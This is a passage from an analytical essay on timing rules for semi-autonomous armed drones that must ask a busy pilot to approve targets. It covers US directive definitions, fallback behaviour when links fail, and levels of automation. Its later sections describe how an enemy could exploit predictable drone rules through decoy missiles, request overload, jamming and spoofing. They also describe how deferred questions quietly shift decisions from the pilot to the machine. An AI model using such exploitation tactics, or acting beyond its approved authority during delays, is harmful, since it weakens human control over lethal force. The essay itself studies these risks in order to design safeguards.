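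The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon matters just as much for timing. Such a weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but its software may choose when to fire. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. The pilot can therefore legitimately avoid some handbacks by approving a whole flight. If she has approved a flight of four hostile fighters and the tracks of two of them cross, the drone doesn't need to distinguish between them. But if one of the crossing tracks belongs to an aircraft outside the flight, choosing between them would mean selecting a target, and the drone would be acting as an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval.

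The directive exempts some systems from that approval, mainly where there is no time to consult a person. They include weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. The exemption covers only materiel targets, and an operator must supervise and be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the closest the directive comes to a time limit on human intervention, and it does not specify a number of seconds.

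The directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, "such as by clearly indicating what actions operators need to perform" and which ones the system will perform. Interfaces must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Based on Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, a display that met the first requirement might have warned the officer that "ready" meant "fire". But a display could meet all of these requirements and still appear at the worst possible moment.

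The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not to select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version drops this separate rule and mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure. The practical change may be small, because a semi-autonomous weapon is still confined to the targets its operator chose. But the 2023 version doesn't specify what an armed drone should do when it can't reach its operator.

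This text may already be out of date. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

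It is hard to predict how much a revision would change. Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change and that the Pentagon had already announced the update. The memorandum says the update should ensure AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That language could support a rule about who decides while a request waits, but it is far from being one itself. Outsiders can't fill the gaps by studying past decisions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

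### Applying the methods to an engagement

Together, these rules suggest a procedure for the opening case. It starts before takeoff, when the pilot or her commander makes the choices they can foresee. They name the flight of aircraft the drone may attack. They decide that if the drone loses track of an approved target, it will lock its weapon and keep following from a safe distance, then break off when the chance of a shot has gone. Using the comparison from the scheduling models, they set how much worse missing a deadline must be than disturbing an evasion before the drone may interrupt. If the pilot is likely to be too busy to catch the drone's mistakes, they can give it an easier task, as the test pilot's risk calculation would suggest.

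The timeline below uses the earlier invented figures, in which the pilot needs ten seconds to understand the question and five to answer it. The fallback can start at the 40th second, so *f* is zero.

| Time | What happens | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A second aircraft from outside the approved flight crosses the target while a missile closes on the pilot | Locks its weapon, keeps following both aircraft and lights a small signal with a countdown |
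| 0–20 s | The pilot evades | Holds its routine reports and saves any that bear on the question |
| 20 s | The missile misses | Sends the request with a short summary |
| 30 s | She understands the situation | Keeps following |
| 35 s | She answers | Carries out her answer |
| 40 s | The chance of a shot ends | Breaks off and reports it, if no answer has come |

The plan leaves her five spare seconds. If the missile is still in the air at 20 seconds, the ratio the commander set determines whether the drone interrupts her or uses up the spare seconds. If she still can't answer, she loses the shot, but she already knows what the drone will do.

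The countdown lets the pilot take the question early if she can, much as the Army aviators could accept or postpone a transfer, which helped them understand their situation better. It could also let her postpone the question. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes interventions that pause or change an automated process for a limited time, after which the automation resumes. The person should see clearly that it has resumed and should not have to remember to switch it back on. Herrmann wrote about workplaces and parked cars, but the idea suits a cockpit well. The pilot could press one button to hold the drone for ten seconds, and the hold would end by itself if she forgot it. The hold must not extend the deadline, and the countdown has to keep running while she waits.

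The summary should be short enough to read in a few seconds. It might show when the tracks merged, the software's best estimate of which one she approved, the evidence for that estimate, that the weapon is locked, and when the drone will break off. The evidence matters because people tend to accept a machine's conclusion. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and others in which about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. It also reports work by Mosier and others in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they didn't use all the available cues. A pilot with 20 seconds left is under that kind of pressure, and she could very easily make a mistake if the summary named only the likelier track.

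Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. Its parts come from different settings, none of them combat, and each part becomes less reliable once an enemy is involved.

### Where the procedure could fail

The most obvious problem is that there may be no safe fallback. A car that stops on a motorway is in some danger, but usually less than one that drives on blind. A drone that circles within range of an enemy fighter, however, is an easy target, and one that breaks off may leave the pilot it was protecting exposed. The best solution is to choose a different fallback for each stage of the mission, so that the drone circles while it is far from any threat, follows at a distance during an approach, and leaves by a set route once somebody fires at it. This reduces the risk, but the pilot may misremember which fallback is in force, so the display would have to show it all the time.

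Deciding when a phase has ended is harder in combat than on a flight deck, because no altimeter reading shows that an evasion is over. The software could rely on events it can detect, such as the missile warning going quiet or the pilot switching her weapons to safe. But the warning may go quiet because the sensor has lost the missile, or there may be a second missile. If the software waited for five seconds of silence before sending its request, the request would reach the pilot at the 25th second and leave her no spare time. Letting her declare the end of the phase avoids the guesswork but gives her one more thing to do. A reasonable compromise might be to accept whichever comes first, her button press or five seconds of silence, with the deadline overriding both.

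A slow link also shortens the time available. If a message takes two seconds each way, the request has to leave the drone by the 21st second instead of the 25th, even without a buffer. When the pilot's answer arrives, the picture she judged is at least 19 seconds old, because the request took two seconds to reach her, she took 15 to answer, and the reply took another two. An aircraft at 500 knots flies almost five kilometres in that time. The drone must check that her answer still fits the situation before it acts, and ask again or break off if it doesn't. It would also help to put the timing software in the pilot's aircraft, where the information about her workload is fresh, and to have her aircraft confirm that each request has arrived. Without that confirmation, the drone can't distinguish a pilot who is too busy to answer from one who never received the question.

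### An enemy who knows the rules

An enemy, unlike bad weather, can learn a regulation and time an attack to exploit it. If drones hold their questions while the pilot evades a missile, an enemy has a reason to fire one just to stop the questions, whether or not it hits. The opening case could itself be deliberate, with one aircraft attacking the pilot while another crosses the target's path to spoil the identification. If the drone always breaks off after 40 seconds without an answer, the enemy needs only one missile to let the target escape.

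An enemy could also provoke questions to overload the pilot. If each takes 15 seconds to answer, a manoeuvre that confuses three drones creates 45 seconds of work, and one that confuses eight creates two minutes. Limiting the number of requests would protect the pilot, but the enemy could then fill the quota with worthless questions and block an important one. Ranking requests by deadline and consequence works better than a simple limit if the software estimates the consequences correctly under deception, which is difficult.

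Jamming can also trigger a lost-link plan. In December 2011, Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his colleagues had jammed the drone's link and then fed it false satellite navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its software directed it home. American officials disputed the story, which may not be true. But the method he described is a good reason not to let an armed drone follow a predictable route whenever its link fails.

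Designers can make the rules harder for an enemy to exploit by varying the fallback between missions, keeping the thresholds secret and treating a sudden burst of ambiguous tracks as a sign of attack. But secrecy and variation make the drone less predictable to its own pilot. Varying the rules only between missions seems the better balance, because the pilot can learn that day's rules at the briefing, while the enemy would have to work them out during the flight.

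The American directive does help here, because it requires tests "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" and its definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and faulty human-machine interaction. A test team could reasonably conclude that it has to let an opposing side study the timing rules and attack them. Testing only whether requests arrive promptly in an undisturbed simulation would not show whether the rules withstand such attacks.

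### Who decides while a request waits

Even a deferral that works perfectly can shift authority from the person to the machine. If a drone delays its question for 20 seconds and acts in the meantime, the machine has decided what to do during those 20 seconds. Chen and colleagues reproduce a well-known scale of ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion once a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person as necessary. If a drone that officially works at level 5 postpones its question, acts, and informs the operator afterwards, it has worked at level 7 during the evasion, although nobody approved a change of level.

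How serious this is depends on what the drone does while it waits. If it keeps following both aircraft with its weapon locked, the pilot keeps most of their options. Breaking off is harder to undo, and firing can't be undone. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme reserves weapon release for a person, so its drones shouldn't fire while they wait. But a decision not to fire can also lead to deaths if the hostile aircraft then shoots down somebody else.

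Waiting can determine the outcome even when the drone appears to do nothing. The pilot needs 15 seconds to make an informed choice and the shot expires at the 40th second, so the fallback determines the outcome after the 25th second. A request that arrives at the 30th second looks like human control because a person receives a question and can press a button, but she can only guess or let the time run out. A countdown to the 40th second would not show this, so the display should also mark the 25th second, after which she no longer has enough time to think.

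The usual argument that the pilot keeps her authority because she agreed the fallback in advance holds when events match the ones she had in mind. But she may have chosen "break off if you lose the target" while thinking of clouds and a faulty sensor, not of an enemy about to shoot down a tanker aircraft. The more general her instruction, the more the machine has to decide whether it covers the present case. The directive's distinction between a specific group and a type of target limits this for decisions to attack, but the directive has no equivalent for decisions to wait or withdraw.

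A commander could make the transfer explicit instead. The mission plan would state what the drone may do while a question for the pilot waits, and for how long. A log would record when each question arose, when the drone sent it and what the drone did in between. Investigators could then distinguish a pilot who chose badly from one who had no time to choose. The pilot still wouldn't regain the decision, but whoever approved the waiting rule would be responsible for it.

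The question may change as doctrine develops. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a non-public April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That is compatible with the document, since the passage concerns the future.

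A drone of that kind would announce what it was about to do, rather than ask a question that could be deferred. A busy pilot would have to notice the announcement in time to stop the attack. If she did not respond, the attack would go ahead, as it does with a Patriot battery in automatic mode.
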